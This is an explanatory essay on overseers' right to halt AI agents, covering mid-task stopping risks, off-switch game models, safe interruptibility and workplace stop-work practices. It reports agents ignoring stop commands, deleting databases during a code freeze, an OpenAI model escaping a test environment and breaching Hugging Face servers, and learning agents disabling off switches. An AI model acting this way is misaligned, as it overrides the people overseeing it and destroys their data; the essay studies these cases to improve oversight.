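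Agents are harder to resume because the team has to restore the files, accounts and outside services, as well as the conversation, to their state when the session ended. OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and noted that the model wouldn't necessarily misbehave in the same way each time, partly because the company couldn't reconstruct the environment perfectly. The team can tolerate chance variation if it can run many replays, but a poor reconstruction is a worse problem because it may remove the weakness that the agent was about to exploit.

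The transcript gives the team most of what it needs to know about why a session ended, so the overseer can remain free not to give a reason. A colleague or an automated classifier can rate how alarming the last few turns were, and the team can use that rating to reweight the sessions that continued. The team doesn't need to know about reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a dentist's appointment. The transcript is insufficient only when the overseer noticed something a later reader would miss, and an optional comment box would sometimes capture that.

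The team also doesn't have to resume every session. If all 389 testers in alarming conversations leave and colleagues resume 100 of those sessions, chosen at random, about 90 will fail. Applying that 90% to all 389 gives 350 failures and returns the estimate for the chatbot to 71.7%, typically within about one percentage point. The sessions must be chosen at random because colleagues who could pick their own would probably avoid the worst ones.

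Saving the session therefore reduces *F*, the loss from a false stop, which lowers the threshold for stopping, *F*/(*F* + *M*). *M* is the loss from a missed stop, which in a contained chatbot test is mainly harm to the tester. If losing the session would be just as bad, the tester should stop only when he is more than 50% sure that he needs to. If a saved session and a colleague reduce *F* by nine-tenths, the threshold falls to about 9%.

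For an agent under test, *M* can be much larger. OpenAI's model got out of its restricted environment during an evaluation and published work that other people had already copied by the time the company took it down. Stopping that run promptly would have been worth losing a lot of data. A team would also find that kind of run the hardest to resume.

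## What can go wrong when an agent is stopped mid-task

If a team stops an evaluation too early, it learns less. Stopping an agent that is doing real work can also leave the work half done, which is sometimes worse than not starting. Gaube and colleagues say that good oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. The size of these risks depends mostly on when the overseer halts the agent and how much of its work people can undo.

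### Three moments in the migration

Suppose the coding agent has to move 100,000 customer records, and the approver decides to halt it.

The migration is in a safe state if the overseer halts the agent before it has written any data. The company loses a little time, because the agent has already read the old database and drawn up a plan, but the website still runs on that database and a colleague can start again tomorrow.

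If she halts it halfway through the copying, the effect depends on how the company designed the migration. If the website keeps using the old database until the copying is finished, the partial copy harms nobody, though someone will have to recopy the records of customers who have since changed their details. The company may instead be moving customers over in batches, with each batch going live in the new database as soon as the agent has copied it. A halt then leaves two live databases, and staff who look in the wrong one will find an old address or no record at all.

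The worst time to stop the agent is during the final switch to the new database. Suppose the website runs on ten servers and the agent switches them one by one. If the approver halts it after six, each customer's order goes to the old or new database depending on which server receives it, and the two sets of records differ more as orders come in. It would be safe to finish the switch if the copy is sound, or to reverse it if the agent has only just begun.

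Engineers can make more of these moments safe. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to it. Databases also offer transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent copies 1,000 records per transaction, a halt loses the work on at most 1,000 records. But a rollback can destroy good work. An hour after the switch, the new database contains orders that the old one lacks, and going back would lose them unless someone copied them across first. Once the agent has deleted the old database, the company can go back only if it has a backup.

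### Commands already sent

Stopping an agent usually means stopping the language model that chooses its next step. The model writes commands, and a surrounding program passes them to a database or an email server, which executes them. If an overseer presses stop a second after the agent has sent a command to delete an old customer table, the agent will stop, but the database may still delete the table.

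Even the model may take a moment to stop. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, studied interruptions on vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once. Across 18 trials, cancelled requests delivered a total of 170 tokens (words or parts of words) after they should have stopped. In one case, a new request waited 3.21 seconds because the server could not interrupt work it had already started. The researchers, who work at the chip company Nvidia, built a system that first revokes the old request's permission to release output and then cleans up. When they tested it by replaying recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output got through. The system controls what leaves the model's server, so it cannot recall a command that the database has already received.

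Rewinding the conversation doesn't help either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns from an agent's conversation undoes neither a change to a file nor a request to an outside service. If someone rewinds the refund agent to a point before it paid a customer, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay her again. Checkpoints of the files and running programs work better, because they can restore what the agent changed on its own machine. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the conversation and the agent's surroundings together, and keeps information from the abandoned attempt for the agent to use in the next one.

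Effects on the outside world are harder to reverse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares recovery systems for agents and concludes that none removes the need to deal with effects that have reached outside services. People can only compensate for such effects, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that the ability to undo an outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion, was even rarer.

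Delaying an effect is often easier than reversing it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which holding an agent's outgoing actions in a queue for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. If the refund agent's payments waited in a queue for ten minutes, an overseer who stopped the agent could also cancel the last ten minutes of payments. Customers would get their money ten minutes later.

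### Stop commands that did not work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's computer and can act without waiting for instructions. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages rapidly and ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone. She wrote that she had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Krebs on Security, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes a screenshot in which she told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she killed all the processes on the machine. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

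Yue had come to trust the agent after it did well on a small test inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believes the size of her real inbox triggered compaction. Compaction shortens an agent's conversation when it grows too long for the model to read, and it may have removed her instruction to ask first. All these accounts rest on her own posts, but she published screenshots, and an AI safety researcher has little reason to invent an embarrassing story.

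Yue already had an unconditional right to stop the agent. It was her inbox, so nobody could demand a reason, withhold permission, penalise her or overrule her. But she had no stop command that worked without the agent's cooperation. The messages she sent from her phone could work only if the agent read and obeyed them, whereas killing the processes required neither.

A stop order given well in advance can also fail. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, said the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This account too comes from the user. Whatever form the freeze took, the agent evidently still had the access to delete the data.

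Sometimes a person has no time to stop an agent. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and the backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage, and the company eventually recovered its database from a three-month-old backup (TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). None of these reports mentions an attempt to stop the agent, and hardly anyone could have noticed the problem and stopped it in nine seconds. A right to halt the agent would not have helped, though a right to refuse the command would have if the agent had asked first.

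If a precise stop fails, the overseer may have to use a cruder one, as Yue did when she shut down every process on her computer. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader shutdown, such as disconnecting a data centre rather than one chip, can cause more collateral damage. An approver who can't stop only the agent might have to shut down the database server, which would take the website offline. A false alarm would then do the company far more harm than losing a few minutes of the agent's time.

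### How sure the approver should be

The cost of a needless halt therefore depends on when and how the agent is stopped, and so does the probability of trouble that justifies halting. Let *C* be the cost in dollars of a needless halt and *L* the loss from missing a necessary one. As with stopping in general, the approver should halt the agent when the probability of trouble exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). The table applies this rule to the migration, using an invented value of $50,000 for *L*.

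| When she halts the agent | Cost of a needless halt | Halt if the probability of trouble exceeds | The same, if halting prevents only half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it writes anything | $500 | 1% | 2% |
| During copying, with the website still on the old database | $2,000 | 4% | 7% |
| During the final switch | $20,000 | 29% | 44% |

In every row, a needless halt does less harm than a missed one, as the last premise of the case for an unconditional right requires. But that doesn't always justify halting on a hunch. A 10% suspicion is a good enough reason to halt the agent during copying but a poor one during the switch.

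The third column is calculated as if a justified halt prevents the whole loss and costs nothing. That is unlikely during the switch, because any halt leaves orders split between two databases, and some of the damage may already have happened. If a halt costs $20,000 whether or not it is justified, and a justified halt prevents only half of the $50,000 loss, the approver should halt only when the probability of trouble exceeds 20,000/25,000, or 80%.

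She can often do better by waiting for the next safe moment. Suppose the switch will finish in one minute, after which a needless halt would cost only $2,000. If something is wrong, waiting adds $10,000 of damage, but she can still avoid the other $40,000. Under the original assumption about justified halts, stopping at once is best only if the probability of trouble exceeds 64%. Between about 5% and 64%, she should let the switch finish and then halt the agent. If a company gives her only an immediate stop button, she can't choose the best option across most of the probability range.

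### A warning from aviation

Pilots who break off a landing, or "go around", also take a risk. This matters for any effort to make crews go around more often, which they do on only about 3% of unstable approaches. In about one in ten go-around reports, crews describe a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running low on fuel, according to Blajev and Curtis. Crews who had trouble may be more likely to file a report, so the share among all go-arounds could be lower. In flight data from more than 1,500 go-arounds, crews flew too fast for their extended wing flaps in 2.4% of cases on single-aisle jets and 3.4% on twin-aisle jets. Other hazards included losing control of the aircraft and coming too close to another one.

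Blajev and Curtis conclude that crews should go around (abandon the landing and climb away) only when landing would be riskier. The manoeuvre is harder because pilots get little practice. A short-haul pilot goes around perhaps once or twice a year, and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. A person who approves an agent's actions may never have practised stopping an agent mid-task.

The most dangerous go-arounds were often late ones. The project reviewed 64 accidents and serious incidents and rated 18 of the go-arounds as high risk and 25 as moderate. The crew had delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases and 8% of the moderate ones. In 50% of the high-risk cases and 8% of the moderate ones, the situation was already complex when the crew decided. The sample was small and not random, and a difficult situation may cause both the delay and the danger. Still, these figures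 suggest that making an overseer justify a stop beforehand could make the stop more hazardous as well as less likely.

Stopping an agent is often less risky than this comparison suggests, because an agent that has just finished a batch can usually wait an hour without harm.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to calculate the value of an overseer's veto over an agent's proposed action. In the game, a robot aims to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, an outcome with a value of zero.

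Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without a check yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A perfect human check yields 6, because the human allows every good action and blocks every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot designed to benefit a fully rational human never does worse by waiting for her decision, even if it is almost certain that its action is good. She would block the action only if it were bad for her.

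Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. The average falls to

6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which is better than acting without a check only while *e* is below 0.4. When good and bad actions matter equally, a veto over an agent that is right more often than not helps only if the overseer errs less often than the agent does. If 95% of the agent's actions were good, she could be wrong no more than 5% of the time. If a bad action did 19 times as much harm as a good one did good, however, the veto would help as long as she was wrong less than half the time.

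Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have an off switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". The toddler has little idea whether the car is driving safely, so pressing the switch gives the car almost no information.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the human to err at different rates on good and bad actions, as real overseers do. In the example, the average with a veto is 6(1 − *f*) − 4*m*, where *f* is the share of good actions she refuses and *m* is the share of bad ones she allows.

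| Overseer | Bad actions she blocks | Good actions she refuses | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Inattentive | 13.6% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Inattentive and a little too cautious | 13.6% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Moderately careful | 60% | 10% | 3.8 |
| Moderately careful, but must give a reason | 40% | 5% | 3.3 |

The inattentive overseers block dangerous actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers. Their veto still adds some value if they never block a good action, but a few mistaken refusals make it harmful. So an employer who knows that an overseer can't tell good actions from bad has a reason to withhold an unconditional veto.

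Making her justify each refusal may not help. In the last two rows, the requirement halves her mistaken refusals, but she also lets more bad actions through, and the average falls. These rates are invented, and a requirement that removed only mistaken refusals would help.

A veto is also less dangerous if someone can reverse it later. In the original game, wrongly blocking an action loses its full value of 10. Suppose a manager can approve the action the next morning, and the delay reduces its value by only 1. If he reverses only the mistaken refusals, the average becomes 6 − 4.6*e*, and the veto helps as long as the overseer is wrong less than about 87% of the time. The right to stop the agent can still be unconditional under this arrangement, but the manager would have to be a good judge himself, and some opportunities would be gone by morning.

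### Objections to the off-switch game

In the game's simplest model of human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which may be too optimistic. Anthropic's testers fit this model, since they had little to lose, but tired or inattentive approvers could make the same mistakes when the stakes are high.

With this kind of human error and a bell curve of possible values for the action, the benefit to the robot of waiting is

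σ² × *r* − |μ| × *q*.

Here, μ is the action's expected value, σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about it, *r* measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's true value, and *q* is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The more confident a robot is in its judgement, the less it gains from a responsive overseer, and a confident robot may do better by ignoring her.

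Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a wrongly confident robot will be hard to correct, while one that is too uncertain will be of little use. Wängberg and colleagues note that even a robot whose only purpose is to benefit a human may have an incentive not to let her decide if it judges her too irrational. An overseer's power to stop an agent therefore shouldn't depend on the agent's estimate of her reliability. Her employer can limit her veto if she is unreliable, but should base the limit on measured error rates.

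The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows what changes when she doesn't. In one example, an AI assistant has code that can delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running modern code on version 1.0 crashes the system, for a payoff of −5, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to run, for a payoff of −1.

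If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 7/4. If it could tell her which code it had, she could block both mismatches and the average would be 2. The example gives an employer a reason to let an agent skip some approvals, and a stronger reason to show the approver what the agent knows.

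Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human additional but incomplete information can make the assistant defer less under the best joint policy, but it never reduces the value of the best joint policy.

Asking also takes time. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the main results of the off-switch game depend on human feedback carrying no penalty. If each check reduced the payoff by 1 in the example with values of +10 and −10, the overseer's error rate would have to be below 30% instead of 40%. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to tasks with many steps, in which the agent chooses whether to act or ask and the human chooses whether to trust it or intervene. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds separate penalties for asking and for overseeing. In one of its cases, a human who can't tell a good proposal from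 a bad one shuts down both, so the company loses the good proposal and also bears the penalty for the check.

The first version of the game has only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. The game can show when a veto helps, but not that a real agent will leave the switch alone.

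### When stopping changes what an agent learns

Repeated stops can also affect an agent's later behaviour if it learns from experience. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error to collect rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

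An agent could learn to avoid being stopped, for example by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. The agent then has no incentive to prevent or seek interruptions.

Whether being stopped distorts what an agent learns depends on its learning method. Q-learning, a common method, updates its estimate of an action's value using the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it. A forced stop therefore doesn't distort the estimate in the long run. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent takes next, even if a human forced it, so the agent learns to assign less value to situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this: updating with the action the agent would have chosen if left alone.

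The proofs behind their guarantee require the agent to ignore some stop commands during training, though less and less often over time. If a person always stopped the agent in the same situation, it might never learn what to do there. Under the formula for one idealised agent, it would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. A company could accept this in a simulation, but hardly with a robot working near people.

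*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turns the problem into a simple test in which an agent can disable its own off switch. It notes that policy-gradient methods, which strengthen rewarded behaviour, are not safely interruptible without modification. Developers train many of today's language-model agents with such methods. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together.

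Halting a coding agent usually won't change how it behaves in later sessions, because most deployed agents don't learn from each session. But its developer may use recorded sessions to train a later version. Suppose approvers tend to halt the agent after it reports a doubt about its own work, and the developer scores every halted session as a failure. The next version could learn to report fewer doubts. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving halted sessions out of the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. Nobody has shown that halts have made a deployed agent more secretive, but a developer can reduce the risk by recording whether each halt was justified before using the session for training.

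Orseau and Armstrong left open how to train an agent for interruptions it knows about in advance, such as an hour's shutdown every night at 2 a.m. The agent shouldn't resist the shutdown, but it should prepare so that tasks in progress suffer as little damage as possible. In the migration, it would finish the current batch and not start the final switch at 1:59.

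## Conditions and safeguards that could accompany the right

An agent can prepare for a shutdown it knows about in advance, but most stops come as a surprise, so a company has to decide beforehand what will happen when one occurs. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the EU's oversight rules don't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the halt was a mistake.

A company could handle an overseer's right to end an AI interaction in at least five ways. It could let any overseer end the AI system's task without having to give a reason. It could let overseers pause the task freely but require a second person to end it. It could let them leave at will and keep a relief overseer ready. It could let them stop the system freely and hold a blame-free review afterwards. Or it could impose breaks, rotate staff and automate some stops, so that less depends on the overseer's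 own judgement.

### Termination with no questions asked

If overseers could end tasks freely, the reviewer could permanently shut down the refund agent, and the company would have to send its customers to human staff or set up a new agent. The red-teamer could close his session at turn 60, and nobody would resume it. The approver could abandon the migration at any stage. None of them would have to give a reason, and managers could object only afterwards.

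This removes every deterrent that an employer controls, and it works at midnight when nobody else is awake. But a conscientious overseer may use it less often than a weaker right, because a mistaken termination costs so much. Suppose that in the migration a needless pause costs $2,000 and a needless termination $20,000. By the earlier calculation, a pause is justified once the probability of trouble reaches 4%, but a termination only once it reaches 29%. An approver who sees a 10% chance of trouble should pause the agent if she can, but let it continue if her only choice is to terminate the task.

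The power to terminate an agent adds little to the power to pause it, because a paused agent does no more harm than a terminated one as long as nobody resumes it before looking into the problem.

### Free pauses and Toyota's andon cord

If overseers could freely pause an AI interaction, the reviewer could suspend the refund agent at once, and a duty manager would decide whether to restart or retire it. The red-teamer could save his session, and the head of the evaluation would decide whether to end it. The approver could halt the migration at the next safe point, and a database specialist would decide whether to resume, reverse or abandon it.

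The company must also decide what happens if the second person is slow to respond. Toyota has dealt with a similar problem on its assembly lines, where a worker who notices a fault pulls the andon cord, a rope above the line. Toyota UK's *Andon* describes this as permission for every worker to stop production, but the line doesn't stop at once. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's own description, and Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) adds details from a manual by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier:

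1. The worker pulls the cord.
2. An alarm sounds, and a light shows the team leader which station needs help.
3. The line keeps moving towards the next "fixed position", the point at which workers finish one complete job. The leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to reach the worker and help.
4. If they fix the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Most pulls end this way.
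5. Otherwise, the line stops at the fixed position.

Even then, only one segment of the line stops. Small buffers between segments keep the next one supplied for about ten minutes at most.

If the team leader doesn't come, the line stops. The approver's company could copy this by having the agent halt unless a specialist resolves the problem within, say, five minutes. If the halt needed a manager's confirmation instead, the agent would carry on whenever the manager was asleep. Stopping at a fixed position also helps, because interrupting people halfway through a job can cause new mistakes. In the migration, the agent could stop at the end of a batch of records.

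But the cord doesn't suit harm that happens before help can arrive, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. The company should therefore block irreversible commands as soon as an overseer presses the button, even if it lets the agent finish copying a batch. The cord also doesn't give workers an unconditional right to stop the line, because a leader could overrule them by pulling it again before the line stopped, without fixing anything. A company could prevent this by letting only the overseer who asked for the pause cancel it during those first few minutes.

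How often workers pull the cord varies widely between plants. Steve Schifferes reported in *The triumph of lean production* (BBC, 2007) that workers pulled it 2,000 times a week at a Toyota plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. He attributed the low number at Ford to generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

Liker told Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, that Ford had made a real effort, working with former Toyota people for a couple of years and creating team leaders to answer the cord. Ford's finance department then told the plant that it would compare the plant's results with those of a sister plant without team leaders, and might cut the role if the team leaders didn't prove their value.

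A comparison of two plants can't show how much of the difference came from mistrust, and the number of pulls doesn't measure how many defects got through. But Ford probably didn't have a thousand times fewer defects. Its workers had the cord and permission to use it, so something else was probably holding them back. This is stronger evidence that people fear the consequences of stopping than the survey of pilots, few of whom expected a reprimand for going around.

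The cord also depends on someone answering it. Liker and Meier advise companies not to introduce it until they have people who can respond quickly. Graban mentions a hospital that set up a similar system for patient safety but routed the calls to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

### Leaving when relief is ready

If a relief overseer is available, the first overseer can leave without explaining why, and the AI system can keep running. A colleague can take over a reviewer's unread transcripts, another tester can continue a red-teamer's saved session, and a second approver can answer a prompt that the first left open.

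Cover for overseers who leave early costs less per person in a large team. Suppose each of ten reviewers leaves early on 5% of days, for unrelated reasons. One spare reviewer would be enough on 91% of days. But a company with a single approver on duty at night needs another on call every night, even if the second is rarely needed. The 91% figure also doesn't hold if the same batch of transcripts upsets several reviewers at once.

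The water company's repair crews handed over jobs easily. Havinga and colleagues report that dispatchers tried to give each crew jobs that suited its skills, its fatigue and the time left on its shift, which may have helped. However, safety procedures seldom led these crews to stop. If one crew couldn't follow a procedure at a site, the next crew probably couldn't either, so handing over the job didn't seem to make anyone safer.

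Relieving the overseer has the same weakness when the problem lies with the agent. If an approver leaves because the agent keeps touching the wrong table, and her replacement clicks "allow", the company misses the warning. Eric Bertolet, a safety manager quoted in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, argues that when a worker stops an unsafe job, the employer has to investigate the hazard before giving the job to someone willing to do it. An overseer could signal a problem without giving her reasons if the company let her choose between "I'm leaving" and "I'm leaving, and someone should check the agent".

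### Reviews without blame

A company can let overseers stop interactions unconditionally and still learn from the stops by reviewing them afterwards. When the reviewer halts the refund agent, a colleague could read the transcripts that worried her and discuss them with her. The approver could go through the agent's last commands with a database specialist. The evaluation team could read the end of the red-teamer's session, without asking about his reasons unless he offers them. The company would keep these reviews out of everyone's appraisals. Over time, overseers should learn which warning signs are harmless and make fewer false stops.

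The review risks becoming a penalty in practice. Graban describes the choice from a factory worker's point of view. If she pulls the cord, a lamp lights up with her station's number on it and a supervisor comes over. If she lets a defect pass, the problem appears later, somewhere else, and nobody connects it with her. Graban thinks the supervisor's behavior matters most when a worker has been wrong, especially twice in a row.

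Good overseers will often halt an agent needlessly several times in a row. If the approver is right to halt the agent at a 5% chance of trouble, as in the earlier example, there is a 77% chance that her first five such halts will all prove needless.

Many workers may hesitate to stop unsafe work even when they have formal permission. The RAD Group, a consulting firm, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries. Nearly all had a policy that allowed them to stop unsafe work, but more than 60% said they would neither raise the alarm about a hazard nor step in. Michael Allen, the firm's training director, told Safety+Health that some feared being punished or ostracised, and that others knew another department would have to speed up to compensate. The poll doesn't show how much each reason mattered, and people may behave differently in a real emergency.

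Stop-work policies can create new grounds for blaming workers. Havinga and colleagues note that many employers require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which lets the employer hold them responsible if an accident happens.

A company that reviews every halt can make the review feel less like a penalty by also reviewing an equal number of randomly chosen decisions to let the agent continue. Being reviewed would then no longer single out the person who stopped the work. The person leading the review should have no say over the overseer's pay. The company could also check whether people who have stopped the agent once ever do so again.

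### Breaks and stops that need no decision

Overseers often fail to notice that something is wrong with the agent or with their own attention. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend some measures that don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. Employers can enforce breaks, divide long tasks among several people, and rotate staff between tasks or between working with and without AI.

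The reviewer might take a break every half-hour and spend her afternoons answering complaints herself. The red-teamer might play an abusive character for no more than 50 turns before a colleague took over. The approver might work a shorter shift, and software could block any command to delete the old database until the copy had passed its checks.

The evidence is better for breaks than for rotation. A half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in attention in Mackworth's clock test. Frequent breaks may matter more than long ones. If attention reaches its lowest point after about 35 minutes, an overseer who gets a break every two hours spends 85 of those 120 minutes at that low point. Reviewers may benefit less, because transcripts stay on the screen. The Swedish nurses' ratings also did not show the predicted change around breaks.

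In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue for rotation but don't measure how much it would help people who oversee agents. Rotation could do some harm if the new overseer doesn't know what the agent has been doing.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer is still paying attention. An overseer who misses them could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Suppose a company plants ten bad transcripts in each shift, and a reviewer catches 84% of bad transcripts when she is alert and 69% when she isn't. If missing four or more led to a break, an alert reviewer would get a needless break in 6% of shifts, but the test would detect an inattentive one in only 38%. The company would learn more from the test about a whole team over a month than about one person on one afternoon.

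Planted errors might also improve detection directly, since people miss a smaller share of problems when problems are more common. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the results to judge performance.

There is some promising evidence for automated stops. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reported that new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident. However, a breach that the company already knows about is an easier test than a new one, and the replay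 can't show how often the monitors would stop agents that were doing nothing wrong.

### When people misuse the right

Overseers who stop an agent to get out of work may not succeed. In Safety+Health, the safety specialist Eddie Greer describes stop-work authority this way: "we're not shutting the job down and going home". The job pauses while everyone looks at what went wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who halts an agent that handles refunds could spend the rest of her shift answering the customers it would have served.

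Malice is harder to deal with, because someone who dislikes the product could pause the migration every night. A company may reasonably punish a stop if it can prove that the overseer acted dishonestly, just as members of the miners' safety committee could lose their seats for acting capriciously. Strictly speaking, this makes the right conditional. But honest overseers have little to fear if the employer has to prove dishonesty and a mistaken stop doesn't count as proof. If the free right covers only pauses, that also limits what a malicious overseer can do.

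A developer might want to end a test that is going badly. An overseer's right to end an interaction doesn't give the developer who employs her a right to end the whole evaluation, and stopping rules fixed in advance make it easier to notice if the developer ends it early. Outside evaluators are more vulnerable because a developer can end their work by withdrawing access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows one way to limit that problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. Two of its staff and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report includes a statement about what OpenAI redacted from it. An evaluator who lost access early could likewise publish when the access ended and who decided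 to end it.

One person who halts an agent can also inconvenience thousands of others. If the refund agent serves 600 customers an hour, a ten-minute pause delays 100 of them, while a pause that lasts until the office opens eight hours later delays 4,800. Most of the harm in the second case comes from the slow response, and the company can prevent it by having someone on call. It could also let the reviewer suspend only some of the agent's work, such as refunds above $100, while the agent continues to answer questions.

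### Taking a concern outside the company

Protecting overseers from penalties is hardest to defend when they take a concern outside the organisation. A manager can end a needless pause by restarting the agent, but nobody can take back confidential information, such as customers' records or details of a security flaw, once an outsider has it. Companies therefore need disclosure rules and some way to enforce them. But an employer could also use those rules to punish someone for raising an alarm, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from legitimate enforcement.

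OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, made public on 1 October 2026, illustrates the problem, although the dispute is about how they handled information and dealt with outsiders, not about stopping an AI system. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and on commitments between companies to ensure AI models can still be monitored. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

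OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. Such messages would make it harder for a company to check what employees had shared, but they don't show that anyone shared anything improper.

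The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason she heard was her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

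The public record doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its specific reasons for the dismissals, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts could be partly true. Employees can break a rule while doing valuable safety work, particularly if the company is still writing its policies, as the researchers say it was during the investigation. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, current employees may become more reluctant to contact METR if they believe their colleagues lost their jobs for it. The researchers also fear that OpenAI could use the dismissals to justify limiting outside auditors' access.

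Overseers may need a way to report problems outside their organization because internal reporting doesn't always work. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They wrote, citing The New York Times, that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

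A company could name the outside bodies that overseers may contact, specify what they may share, and require those bodies to keep it confidential. If it later dismissed someone who had used this route, it would have to give written reasons and let a person independent of management hear any dispute. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for part of this, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A promise never to penalise any outside contact would go too far, since it would protect an employee who sold a security flaw to criminals. Specific rules would also help the employer, because it could cite the one an employee had broken.

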